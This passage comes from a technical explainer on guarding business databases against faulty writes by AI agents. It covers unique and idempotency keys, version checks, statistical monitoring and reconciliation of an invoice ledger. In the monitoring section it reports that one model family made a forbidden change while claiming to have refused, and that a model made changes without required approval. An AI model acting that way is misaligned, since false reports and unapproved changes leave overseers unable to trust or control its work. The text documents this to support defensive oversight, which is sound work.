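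A unique key avoids this problem. The database keeps an index of the values in use, and if two transactions insert the same invoice number, the later one waits for the earlier one to finish. If the earlier one commits, the later one fails. For other rules, PostgreSQL offers a stricter mode, `SERIALIZABLE`, which cancels a transaction if the combined result could not have come from running the transactions one after another. The program then has to retry the cancelled transaction. Only one of the 60 attempts used this mode with retries. Some of the others locked tables, which can prevent the race but makes other writers wait. The most extreme one locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row.

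Triggers can also check rules across tables, but they are open to the same race condition unless their author adds locking. Kalumin and Deshpande therefore built constraint indexes, which extend the method behind unique keys to rules across tables. To keep emails unique, the index holds every address in use across all the tables. A transaction reserves its address in the index and locks it until the transaction finishes. If another person already has that address, the transaction fails. If the transaction fails for some other reason, the index releases the reservation.

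In tests on PostgreSQL with 256 clients writing at once, the database kept between 81.4% and 98.7% of its speed without rules when it enforced rules about identifiers and references, and 78.6% when it enforced the limit of five advisees. For most businesses, a slowdown of this size would not noticeably affect an invoice agent. On one workload, the indexes were 2.41 times as fast as the best existing method that also enforced the rule correctly.

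However, the prototype works only if every write calls its functions, because it doesn't intercept ordinary SQL. Kalumin and Deshpande argue that agents are risky precisely because they can bypass the intended route. A company could close this gap by withholding direct write access to the tables and letting the agent call only procedures that use the index. The prototype's developers also wrote the structures for each rule by hand and left automating that step to future work.

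### Idempotency keys

A unique key only works if something in the record identifies that record, and many records contain nothing that does. Two payments of £500 to the same supplier on the same day may be a mistaken duplicate or two genuine payments. An idempotency key solves this by identifying the request instead of the record.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft standard for web APIs, describes how a server can avoid carrying out the same request twice. Before its first attempt, the client (here, the agent's software) generates a random identifier, called the key, and sends it with the request. If the server hasn't seen the key before, it carries out the request and stores the key, usually with a fingerprint computed from the request's content. If the client receives no reply and retries with the same key, the server returns the earlier result instead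 of repeating the work. If the original request is still running, the retry gets a conflict error. If the same key arrives with different content, the server refuses the request, because the client has probably confused two requests.

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the two versions of the payment company's API handle retries of failed requests differently. The first version saves the reply to the first request, even if it was a server error, and returns it for every retry with the same idempotency key. In the second version, a retry tries to complete the failed work. The first version may also remove keys once they are 24 hours old, and treats a request that reuses a removed key as new. An agent run that crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday could therefore pay the same supplier twice.

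Even the best agents, which check whether a write succeeded before they repeat it, need these keys. The first request may still be in transit when the agent checks, so the agent finds nothing and sends it again, and both arrive. In simulated services, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found that frontier models duplicated the write in 56% of such episodes. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a single request twice, because no error prompted the models to check.

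Better reasoning can't remove this risk. An agent that waits a limited time and then retries will complete the task if the first request was lost, but will create a duplicate if that request arrives later. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking made exactly one write in 84% of episodes, and episodes took 50 minutes on average. When software automatically attached a key to every write, agents made exactly one write in 94% of episodes, and the average time was a minute and a half.

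Offering keys on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because the agents used them without special instructions. In the tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two more, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. The server recognises a repeat only by its key, so it treats a retry with a new key as a new request.

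Weaker models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three models a valid key and, in some prompts, an invalid one as well. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", compared with 39 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered only four synthetic tasks and a few labels. A company can avoid the problem by not letting the model handle keys.

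One way is to compute the key from the request. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), software combines the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time window into a key, so a retry within that window carries the same one. But if the agent rewords the invoice's description between attempts, the key changes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by using only chosen fields. For an invoice, the supplier and invoice number would be enough. Such a key also catches the paging loop that reads the same 100 invoices over and over, which random keys would miss because each round sends new requests.

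### Writing from outdated information

Unique keys and idempotency keys prevent duplicate records, but an agent can also damage an existing record by updating it from outdated data. It might read an invoice, spend thirty seconds working out a correction, and save it without detecting that a clerk had changed the invoice in the meantime.

The usual protection is a version number that goes up with every change to the row. The write includes the version that the agent read:

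```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET due_date = '2026-11-30', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 4471 AND version = 17;
```

If the clerk's change has raised the version to 18, this statement changes nothing, and the software around the agent should report the conflict.

A version check treats every change as dangerous, including one that has no bearing on the agent's action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often that blocks harmless work. They defined sixteen operations, such as granting a role or deleting a file, and made another program change the data in PostgreSQL just before each write. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe and others didn't. The scripted trials gave these results:

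| Check at the moment of writing | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Writes blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has this row's version changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this operation still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% reflects the test design, since five of the eleven situations contained a harmful change and an unguarded write did damage in all five. A separate check just before the write did no better here, because the test placed the change between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, though, the separate check was much safer. It let through an unsafe write in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66% when the agent relied on what it had read earlier.

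The check of the operation's own conditions, which looks ideal in the table, catches only problems that someone wrote a condition for. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that had changed the row itself, but not the two that came from other tables. One of those two was a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. The researchers extended the delete statement to search for references, but it still missed any that another transaction was adding at that moment. The problem stopped only when both writers had to lock the file's row first, which raised the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

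The source of the version number also matters. When the small models in the study supplied it themselves, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models gave a number other than the one they had seen, and it sometimes matched the new version. When the surrounding software stored the number, there were no unsafe writes. But the software can't detect which information the model used. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), an agent reasoned from an old copy of the data but submitted the current version number, and the version check passed. In that test, agents with up-to-date information corrupted the result more often than agents with old data (40.6% of runs against 29.1%), apparently because they all tried to fix the same step.

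In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) ran 300 sessions in which agents using GPT-4o, an older model, shared data. Agents based writes on outdated reads in 1% of sessions when they worked strictly in turn and in 35% when three of them passed a support ticket along. The rate was 100% when an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it. Khan designed the workloads to produce different rates, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is in business. Khan also reproduced a real case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

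Both remedies that Khan tested have drawbacks. Checking for conflicts at commit added about 8% to the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) on one workload and no measurable amount on the others. Locking the data in advance multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the editing task, both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session. Unless a person or program redoes that work, a record will be missing even though the method prevented a wrong one.

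### When a rule refuses legitimate work

Constraints can also reject correct records. Some suppliers restart their invoice numbers every January, so a unique key on supplier and number will reject a genuine invoice in the second year. The check for a positive amount rejects credit notes if the company books them as negative invoices. If one invoice in a batch of eighty breaks a rule, the database normally cancels the whole transaction, so the other 79 are not saved either. PostgreSQL can skip the conflicting row and save the rest, but it reports no error, so somebody has to compare the row counts.

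A strict rule can even make the data worse. If the database requires a due date, for example, an agent may invent one. An empty field would be better, because people could see that the date was missing.

Kalumin and Deshpande suggest introducing uncertain rules gradually. The database would at first only report violations, and the administrator would make the rule binding once the reports contained no legitimate records. A rule could also send suspect records to a separate area for review. This part of their design is still a proposal, but a company can do something similar with a nightly query that lists duplicates. The company will need such a query anyway before it adds a unique key, since PostgreSQL won't create the key while the table contains duplicates.

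The information an agent receives about a refused write affects whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues varied this information in situations where no retry was safe. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, but in only 1.6% when they were given the current data and the exact condition that had failed. The database would have refused the retries anyway, but an agent that understands the refusal is less likely to get stuck in a loop.

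### A unique key on the invoice ledger

In the invented example, the agent entered 80 invoices a second time. If the repeats have the same supplier and invoice number as the originals, the unique key rejects all 80. It would miss a repeat with a misread invoice number, or one that the agent attached to a duplicate supplier record.

The key would also help with the retry loop. If the 40,000 rows are repeats of the day's invoices, the database accepts each invoice into the ledger once and rejects the rest. The write cap, by contrast, let in 1,500 rows that someone then had to sort through.

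On the day with 1,020 invoices, the ledger now gains 1,000 rows instead of 1,080. Of these, 25 are faulty, down from 105: 10 record invoices that no supplier sent, and 15 have a wrong amount. Another 30 real invoices are missing. However, the total is exactly the agent's daily average, so the count no longer looks even slightly unusual.

The faulty rows satisfy every constraint on the table, because constraints check whether a record is allowed, not whether it is true. If the agent enters £2,400 for a £4,200 invoice, the database accepts it. Extra rules would catch some of these errors. If the table stores the net amount, the tax and the total, a check that they add up will catch many misread figures. If the mail system registers every incoming document, a foreign key to that register will block an invoice that has no document, unless the agent links it to an unrelated one. None of these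 rules can catch the missing invoices, because the agent never tried to write them to the database.

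## Detecting unusual write patterns

Statistical monitoring compares the number and makeup of the records written in a run with a baseline, the range of write activity observed in normal operation, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. It can detect a run that writes far more rows than usual, which a constraint can't do because it checks one row at a time.

The method doesn't require knowing what the correct data would be. For example, you can tell that the retry loop's 40,000 rows in two hours are wrong without opening an invoice. One monitoring program can therefore cover every agent and table, including tables nobody has written rules for.

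Covering every run matters because agents fail irregularly. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on 20 business tasks, with 2,128 runs in all, and compared the database before and after each run. No model damaged the data in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a single trial would have missed the problem 84% of the time. A row count wouldn't reveal that fault, but the irregularity is a good reason not to rely on pre-deployment tests.

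Monitoring can also be fast and use little compute. LinkedIn keeps data for analysis in a table format that records the number of rows and empty fields at every write. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (Verma, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads only these figures. It covers more than 200,000 tables, compared with about 3,000 when LinkedIn had to scan the data. Half of its signals are ready within five minutes, while scheduled scans took 2 to 24 hours.

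### Where the counts come from

The most useful source is usually the audit log, because it records which account made each change. A monitoring program can instead subscribe to the database's change stream, which comes from the internal log that databases keep for recovering from crashes and copying data to other servers. In PostgreSQL, this stream delivers changes as they commit but doesn't include the account that made them. The source with the least overhead is the row count that the database returns after each statement, which a proxy can add up as it would for a write cap.

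An agent's own report cannot replace a comparison of the database. In Khurdi's tests, one model family made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, and only the comparison revealed the change.

Some security products read SQL from network traffic. *MemTraceDB* (2025), a paper on reconstructing user activity in MySQL, points out that this method misses connections made on the database machine itself and that disguised commands can evade it. For agents that work through an API, *TraceAegis* (2025) collects the calls at the gateway, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

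Each write must include the agent's identity and run number so that each agent's writes can be counted separately. Suppose four agents share one account, and each writes an average of 1,000 rows a day with a standard deviation of 50. Their combined total has a standard deviation of 100, because independent variations partly cancel out. If one agent writes 160 rows more than its average while the others write their usual amount, its own count is 3.2 standard deviations above average, which is suspicious, but the combined total is only 1.6 above, which is within normal variation.

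Verma and colleagues had to add the writer's identity to LinkedIn's tables because routine maintenance, such as merging small files, looked like new data and distorted the monitor's signals. The identity let the monitor filter out these writes.

The run number links side effects to their cause. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) ran each action in an isolated environment to find every change it triggered on ServiceNow, including those made by business rules. They read the changes from the audit log and removed timestamps and other bookkeeping. A live system has many writers at once, so a company needs an identifier, such as the run number, to separate their changes. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) uses such identifiers for a check that requires no statistics. A verifier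 matches each database change to a logged action and flags any change without a match.

The software around the agent, rather than the model, should set the run number. A column in the invoice table is a convenient place for it, except for deletions. A deleted row carries the number of the run that created it, so the audit log has to record which run deleted it.

### What to count

The basic signals are the numbers of rows that a run inserts, changes and deletes. They need separate baselines, since five deletions may be more alarming than a hundred extra inserts. Other signals describe the make-up of the run, such as the number of rows per source item or the share of rows that repeat an existing key. On the invented day with 1,020 invoices, and without a unique key on the table, they look like this:

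| Signal | Value on that day | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rows inserted | 1,080, against a normal 1,000 | Any that leave the total in the normal range |
| Rows changed or deleted | 0 | All errors in new rows |
| Rows per invoice received | 1.06, against a normal 1.00 | Extra and missing rows that cancel out |
| Share of repeated keys | 7.4% (80 rows) | Repeats with a misread invoice number |
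| Share of empty fields | Normal | Invented values |
| Distribution of amounts | Almost unchanged | A small number of wrong amounts |

The number of rows inserted is a weak signal here. The share of repeated keys is normally close to zero, so 7.4% would stand out. The ratio of rows to invoices is also informative, and it only requires counting the incoming invoices, not matching them to rows.

A company that can measure repeated keys could often add a unique key instead, so that the database rejects the repeats. Measuring repeats is most useful where a unique key would reject genuine records. If the company does add the key, the monitor should count rejected writes, because the 80 rejections are then the clearest sign that something went wrong.

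### From a count to an alarm

The simplest method is a fixed limit, which suits signals that hardly vary. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023), a study of automatic checks on recurring data jobs at Microsoft, gives the example of a job that always outputs 50 rows, one for each US state. Any other number of rows points to an error.

For a count that varies, the usual measure is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

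z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The day with 1,080 rows has a z of (1,080 − 1,000) / 50 = 1.6. With the usual limit of 3, the monitor raises an alarm only below 850 or above 1,150 rows, so it does not flag this day. If normal counts follow a bell curve, this limit causes a false alarm on about one day in 370. Without that assumption, false alarms could occur on up to one day in nine, because Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/k² of the values in any distribution lie k or more standard deviations from the mean.

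Past accidents distort both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose a week's counts are 930, 965, 990, 1,000, 1,020, 1,040 and 40,000. The mean is now about 6,560 and the standard deviation about 14,700, which puts the upper limit at roughly 50,800. A second loop of the same size would pass. The median (the middle value) and the median absolute deviation, or MAD (the middle value of the distances from the median), barely react:

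robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data are bell-shaped. For this week, the median is 1,000 and the MAD is 35, so the upper limit is about 1,156. The formula fails if more than half of the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This is usually the case for deletions, since most days have none, so a fixed limit works better for them.

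Rare or bursty events call for a model designed for counts. The Poisson model describes independent events at a steady rate, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals its mean. Agents that work in batches produce more uneven counts. The negative binomial model allows for this with an additional parameter, r:

variance = mean + mean² / r

Suppose an agent corrects four invoices on an average day. Under the Poisson model, it makes 11 or more corrections on about one day in 350, so an alarm set at 11 would rarely go off falsely. If the corrections come in bursts and r is 1, the same alarm goes off on one day in twelve. The company would have to raise the limit to 30 to get a false alarm on only one day in 800.

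Many counts also vary by day and hour. If most invoices arrive on Mondays, a single baseline will cause false alarms on Mondays and miss errors on Fridays. The company can keep a separate baseline for each of the week's 168 hours, but four weeks of history then provide only four values per baseline. Tu and colleagues instead subtract the value from a fixed number of periods earlier, such as the same day last week, and monitor the difference. This works with less history but adds noise, because each difference contains the random variation of two days. In the invoice example, its standard deviation would be 71 instead of 50, and an excess of 80 rows would have a z of only 1.1. If a loop inflates one day's count, a normal count a week later will also look like a sharp drop.

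None of these methods remembers the previous day's result. An excess of 80 rows is unremarkable once but suspicious five days in a row. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, S rises by 1.1 for each day with 1,080 rows and reaches 5.5 on day five, which triggers the alarm. If the daily count fluctuated around 1,080 as it normally does around 1,000, an ordinary limit of 3 would take 12 days on average to trigger an alarm. When nothing is wrong and counts follow a bell curve, these CUSUM settings cause a false alarm about once in 940 days. Five days is still slow for a ledger, which by then contains 400 repeated invoices.

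To monitor the values themselves, a program can compare whole distributions. One measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = the largest gap, over all amounts v, between F_new(v) and F_base(v)

Here F(v) is the share of invoices for an amount of v or less. If 30% of today's invoices are for £500 or less, compared with 20% in the baseline, D is at least 0.1. An agent that enters pence as pounds, or the same placeholder in every row, produces a large D. The 15 wrong amounts in the invoice example don't, because among 1,080 rows they can shift any of these shares by at most 1.4 percentage points, while chance alone produces a gap of about 4 points on one day in twenty.

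Companies do not have to build all of this themselves. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, found built-in checks that calculate how many standard deviations a value is from a reference mean, and others that run statistical tests or measure the distance between distributions.

### Why most alarms are false

When bad runs are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 2,000 agent runs a day, two of which are bad, and its monitor detects 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. Each day, the 1,998 good runs would cause about 20 false alarms and the two bad runs would cause an average of 1.8 real ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real, and the people investigating them may stop looking closely. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to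 about 0.09%.

Each extra signal adds false alarms. Six signals, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, could cause up to 120 false alarms a day. Tu and colleagues therefore set a limit on the total false-alarm rate for all the checks on a column, such as 0.1%, and choose the combination of checks expected to find the most errors within that limit.

Some monitors have false-alarm rates far above 1%. Zheng and colleagues cite a result in which formal monitors of agents' recorded steps caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the company would get nearly 600 false alarms a day. In *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025), a detector tested on a public fraud dataset had a false-alarm rate of nearly 48%, largely because it flagged incomplete but valid records as anomalies. Filling in the missing values brought the rate below 10%.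 A company that does this should change only the monitor's copy, since filling in values in the ledger would add invented data to it.

Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row can also reduce false alarms. *MEDIC* (2025), a monitor for particle-collider data, wrongly flags about 18% of individual time windows, and the paper suggests raising an alarm only after several consecutive flags. If the windows were independent, three false flags in a row would occur by chance only 0.6% of the time. But sliding windows overlap, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Waiting also delays the alarm. If the invoice agent is caught in its retry loop, it can write about 15,000 rows over three checks at 15-minute intervals.

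### What published tests show

No published evaluation appears to test whether such monitors detect bad bulk writes by AI agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, found no work that directly addressed execution-level anomaly detection. The closest approaches monitored which tools an agent used. The available detection rates come from related problems.

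Tu and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests of data-quality monitoring, following 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production jobs over 60 successive runs. They measured false alarms by running each method on the real next batch, and detection by replacing that batch with similar data from elsewhere or injecting ten common types of error. Their method outperformed more than 20 others. Google's and Amazon's tools raised few false alarms but missed many errors, because their standard settings didn't adapt to each job.

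The injected changes in volume at least doubled or halved the number of rows, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect an invoice agent writing 8% too many rows. The hardest errors to find in numeric columns were changed or missing digits, which are the kind of error the agent would make by misreading an amount.

Verma and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates for LinkedIn's system, only past incidents that it would have caught. In one, a program marked every record in a table as inactive and dropped about 3% of the rows, which affected 17 applications. They argue that monitoring the arrival times of writes would have revealed this within minutes. This claim is hard to judge because a wrong write can arrive on time. In the invoice example, a 3% drop in rows would be only 0.6 standard deviations.

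*BaseCamp* (2026) reports detection rates for DNA sequencing rather than database writes. A language-model agent compared each new batch with earlier runs, looking for combinations of measurements that didn't fit together. For one type of anomaly, it found 91% of cases, and 88% of its alarms were correct. It typically raised them within an hour, whereas people had taken a median of six days to discover such problems. The 88% depends on the share of runs in the test that were faulty. If one in ten were faulty, the false-alarm rate was about 1.4%. At that rate, if only two runs in 2,000 were faulty, about 6% of alarms would be correct.

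Most research on database activity is about detecting intruders. Shlezinger, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection*, trained models to recognise which user or department a query came from, so that a query typical of an administrator would look suspicious coming from a finance account. On a customer-management database, the best F1 score was 0.97 with 660,000 training examples, but only 0.61 with 60,000. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of cases found), and a perfect score is 1. The method would be of little use against a retry loop, because it replaces all values with question marks and removes repeated queries, so 40,000 inserts look like one ordinary insert.

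*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the closest test involving agents, although it monitored their steps rather than their database writes. The monitors learned from healthy runs what an agent's output, tool calls and timing normally look like, and the main one used a CUSUM to add up deviations over time. It caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Behaviour that goes wrong over many steps is apparently much easier to detect than wrong content.

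Dubey also compared the monitor with a simple program that recalculated the agent's stated total from the data it had received. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. The program caught 60% of failures, or 96% if it also checked that the agent had made every required call. It raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, though with so few runs its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. The comparison suggests using an exact check wherever one is possible.

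The baseline may also need to change when the model does. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one small model. On another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, but it worked well after recalibration. Invoice counts should depend less on the model, since suppliers send the same number whichever model enters them, but a new model may batch its writes differently or retry more often.

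### Responding to an alarm

A company can respond to an alarm without stopping the agent. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends reducing an agent's freedom if its behaviour looks suspicious. The company can pause the agent's actions, restrict it to a dry run (showing changes without making them), require human approval, or revoke its credentials.

The response should depend on the size of the deviation, because a false warning takes up a few minutes of someone's time, while a false pause delays payments. If the company with 2,000 runs paused every run that triggered an alarm, it would interrupt about 20 good runs a day to stop two bad ones. For the invoice agent, the company might send a warning above 1,150 rows, pause the run above 1,300, and revoke write access above 3,000 or after any deletion.

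If the retry loop begins just after a check, the next check, 15 minutes later, finds about 5,000 rows. That is five times a normal day's total and 80 standard deviations above the mean, so even the harshest response is easy to justify without waiting for confirmation. A write cap of 1,500 would have stopped the loop sooner, so the monitor is more useful for tables without a cap or for a loop that stays below it.

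In PostgreSQL, revoking an account's INSERT privilege blocks its next insert, even in an open session. But a transaction that has already inserted rows can still commit them, so the monitor also has to end the session. Stopping a run halfway leaves some invoices unentered, and whoever takes over needs the run number to find out which ones.

Most of these checks run after the commit, when the wrong rows are already in the ledger. A check before the commit can keep them out. The agent writes its batch to a separate table, the monitor calculates the signals, and the rows move to the ledger only if nothing looks unusual. This suits an agent that delivers one batch a day, but not one whose invoices must be available immediately. Holding back the commit, as a proxy does for a write cap, would also work, though it can make other users wait. Verma and colleagues propose building such checks into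 the table format. The format could then refuse a write before anyone read the data, for example if 5% or more of the user IDs were empty.

### Migrations and slow errors

Before a legitimate burst, such as moving 200,000 customer records, an administrator can register the run with its expected number of rows and an end time. The monitor then compares the run with that number instead of a normal day's total. It can therefore flag a migration that writes 230,000 rows, which nobody would notice if the administrator simply switched the monitor off. The company should also exclude the run from the baseline, or the monitor's limits will be too loose for weeks.

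An error that grows slowly can become part of the baseline. Suppose the monitor compares each day with the average of the previous 28, and a faulty supplier lookup adds two more surplus rows each day than the day before. The average lags by about two weeks, so the expected count is never more than 29 rows above it, or 0.6 standard deviations. A limit of 3 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of raising an alarm on any given day. After 100 days, the agent is writing 200 surplus rows a day and has written about 10,000 in total. A CUSUM would probably raise an alarm within two months, but by then the agent would already have written thousands of surplus rows.

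Tu and colleagues assume that the history is free of errors, because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new job. A company can use those checked runs as a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. But the number of invoices grows with the business, so a fixed baseline eventually sets off alarms every day. The number of rows per invoice received is a better signal for a fixed baseline, because growth doesn't change it but surplus rows do.

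## Comparing records with their source

Someone usually has to compare a row with its invoice to find that an amount of £2,400 should be £4,200. Reconciliation does this systematically, comparing the records an agent wrote with their source items to find what is missing, extra or different.

Reconciliation is useful because a record's accuracy depends on facts outside the database. Whether the company owes a supplier £4,200 depends on what the supplier delivered and billed, which the ledger alone can't confirm. The agent's other output can't confirm it either, because it may contain the same mistake. Reconciliation also needs no history of normal activity, and it identifies the faulty record, whereas a statistical alarm only identifies a suspicious run. Unlike permissions, constraints and monitoring, it can identify the 30 invoices that the agent missed.

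The method comes from accounting. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, which auditors use to examine the computer systems of US government bodies, calls for organisations to promptly reconcile the totals in their reports with the source data. It also calls for them to hold data affected by a processing error in "suspense" until someone has investigated and resolved the error.

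### Two directions of testing

Auditors compare records with other evidence in two directions because each direction finds errors that the other can't. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from Australia's auditing standards board, illustrates this with the money a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has recorded too much debt can start from the recorded debts and look for evidence of each one. An auditor who suspects that it has recorded too little has to start from other evidence, such as unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery records that match no invoice, because a missing debt won't appear in the company's records.

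PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for auditors of US public companies, distinguishes existence from completeness. Checking records against their source tests existence and finds invented records, while checking the source against the records tests completeness and finds omissions. The standard lists valuation, whether the amounts are right, as a separate property, so a record can pass both tests and still contain a wrong amount.

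Acowtancy's *Payables*, a chapter of an accountancy course, points out that completeness is harder to test because the auditor is looking for something that nobody recorded. A company that has an AI agent enter its invoices therefore needs a list of incoming invoices that the agent didn't compile. The mail system can keep one, or suppliers can send monthly statements. Without such a list, the company can check only the invoices that were entered.

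### From counts to individual fields

Suppose the company's mail system records every incoming invoice in a table called `received`, with the supplier, invoice number and amount. The amounts come from data files attached by the suppliers, not from the agent. On the day with 1,020 invoices, the company can compare this table with the ledger in increasing detail.

A count, the simplest comparison, shows the surplus of 60 rows but not the 90 extra and 30 missing ones behind it.

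A control total is the sum of a field, calculated separately for the source and the records. Adding up the amounts can reveal a wrong amount, which a count never does. The difference between the totals sometimes also helps identify the cause. If an agent swaps two digits, as in £2,400 for £4,200, the difference is a multiple of nine. But errors can cancel out in a control total too. If the ledger lacks invoices worth £15,000, contains invented ones worth £5,000, and overstates others by £10,000, the total is still correct. Separate totals for each supplier make this less likely and narrow the search. Accountants also add up fields whose sum means nothing, such as invoice numbers, because replacing one invoice with another for the same amount changes that sum.

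Matching by key compares individual records instead of totals. Three short queries cover missing, extra and repeated invoices:

```sql
-- Missing: received but not in the ledger
SELECT supplier_id, invoice_number FROM received
EXCEPT
SELECT supplier_id, invoice_number FROM invoices;

-- Extra: in the ledger but never received
SELECT supplier_id, invoice_number FROM invoices
EXCEPT
SELECT supplier_id, invoice_number FROM received;

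-- Repeated: in the ledger more than once
SELECT supplier_id, invoice_number, COUNT(*)
FROM invoices
GROUP BY supplier_id, invoice_number
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The third query is needed because `EXCEPT` ignores how often a key occurs. An invoice that the agent entered twice has a source, so the second query doesn't list it. To check a single day, the company should limit only the first table in each of the first two queries to that day. The second table must stay complete, or an invoice that arrived on Monday and entered the ledger on Tuesday would be listed as missing for Monday and as without a source for Tuesday. The third query should search the whole ledger, since an agent can repeat an invoice from last month.

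Matching by key still says nothing about the other fields. A fourth query compares the amounts of the matched records:

```sql
SELECT r.supplier_id, r.invoice_number,
       r.amount AS billed, i.amount AS entered
FROM received r
JOIN invoices i
  ON i.supplier_id = r.supplier_id
 AND i.invoice_number = r.invoice_number
WHERE ABS(r.amount - i.amount) > 0.01
   OR (r.amount IS NULL) <> (i.amount IS NULL);
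```

The 0.01 tolerance allows a difference of one penny, which can arise when two systems round the tax differently. The last line covers amounts that are missing on one side. In SQL, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false, so without that line the query would silently omit those rows.

Each field needs its own tolerance. A bank account number has to match exactly, while "Müller GmbH" and "Mueller GmbH" should count as equal once a program has converted both to the same spelling. Percentage tolerances are risky for amounts, because 1% would accept an error of £420 on a £42,000 invoice.

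The comparisons give these results, with and without a unique key on the ledger:

| Comparison | Without a unique key | With a unique key |
|---|---|---|
| Count of rows against invoices | 60 too many | 20 too few |
| Invoices with no row | 30 | 30 |
| Rows with no invoice | 10 | 10 |
| Surplus rows with a repeated key | 80 | 0 |
| Invoices with a wrong amount | 15 | 15 |

The unique key improves the ledger, but it also makes the row count more misleading. Ten of the 1,000 rows are for invoices that nobody sent, so 30 of the 1,020 real invoices are missing. A manager who compares only the two totals may assume that 20 invoices are still waiting for entry.

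Real results are less tidy than this table. If the agent misreads an invoice number, the error appears twice, as an invoice with no row and as a row with no invoice. A second round of matching by supplier, date and amount can pair the two. Duplicate rows also affect the comparison of amounts, which lists a mismatched invoice once for each of its rows, so it makes sense to remove duplicates first.

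### Timing, split records and changing sources

Many differences come from timing rather than error. An invoice that arrives at 23:50 may not be in the ledger until 00:05, so a comparison at midnight, which accountants call the cut-off between the two days, lists it as missing. The company can assign each invoice to the day it arrived and wait a few hours before comparing. Invoices still unmatched go on a list of open items, which the next comparison checks again. That comparison matches the late entries, so a person needs to look only at items that stay open for, say, two days. The wait does little harm if the company pays only invoices it has reconciled.

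The comparison can also produce false differences. If a program reads the ledger at 10:00 and the list of received invoices at 10:02, every invoice that arrived in between looks missing from the ledger. In PostgreSQL, several connections can share a snapshot, a fixed view of the data at one moment. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026) uses this feature to keep an agent's notes consistent with their source texts when someone edits a text between two reads. A mail system and a ledger rarely share a database, so it is simpler to leave anything that arrived in the last hour out of the comparison.

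One source item can also yield several records. If the ledger has a row for each line of an invoice, an invoice with twelve lines correctly produces twelve rows, and the query for repeated keys would flag all of them. The key then has to include the line number, and the program should compare the sum of each invoice's rows with the invoice total. This check finds a missing line, unless another line is too high by the same amount. Conversely, one payment may cover five invoices, and the program then has to compare the payment with their sum.

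Sources can change after the agent has read them. If a supplier replaces an invoice for £4,200 with a corrected one for £4,000, the agent's entry will look wrong in a later comparison, even though it matched the original invoice. The company can avoid this by saving a copy of each source item when it arrives, or at least a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they do. A fingerprint can reveal a change but can't restore the old version. AUASB's guidance warns that a company may discard paper documents after scanning them, and that electronic records may become irretrievable if someone changes the files and no backup exists.

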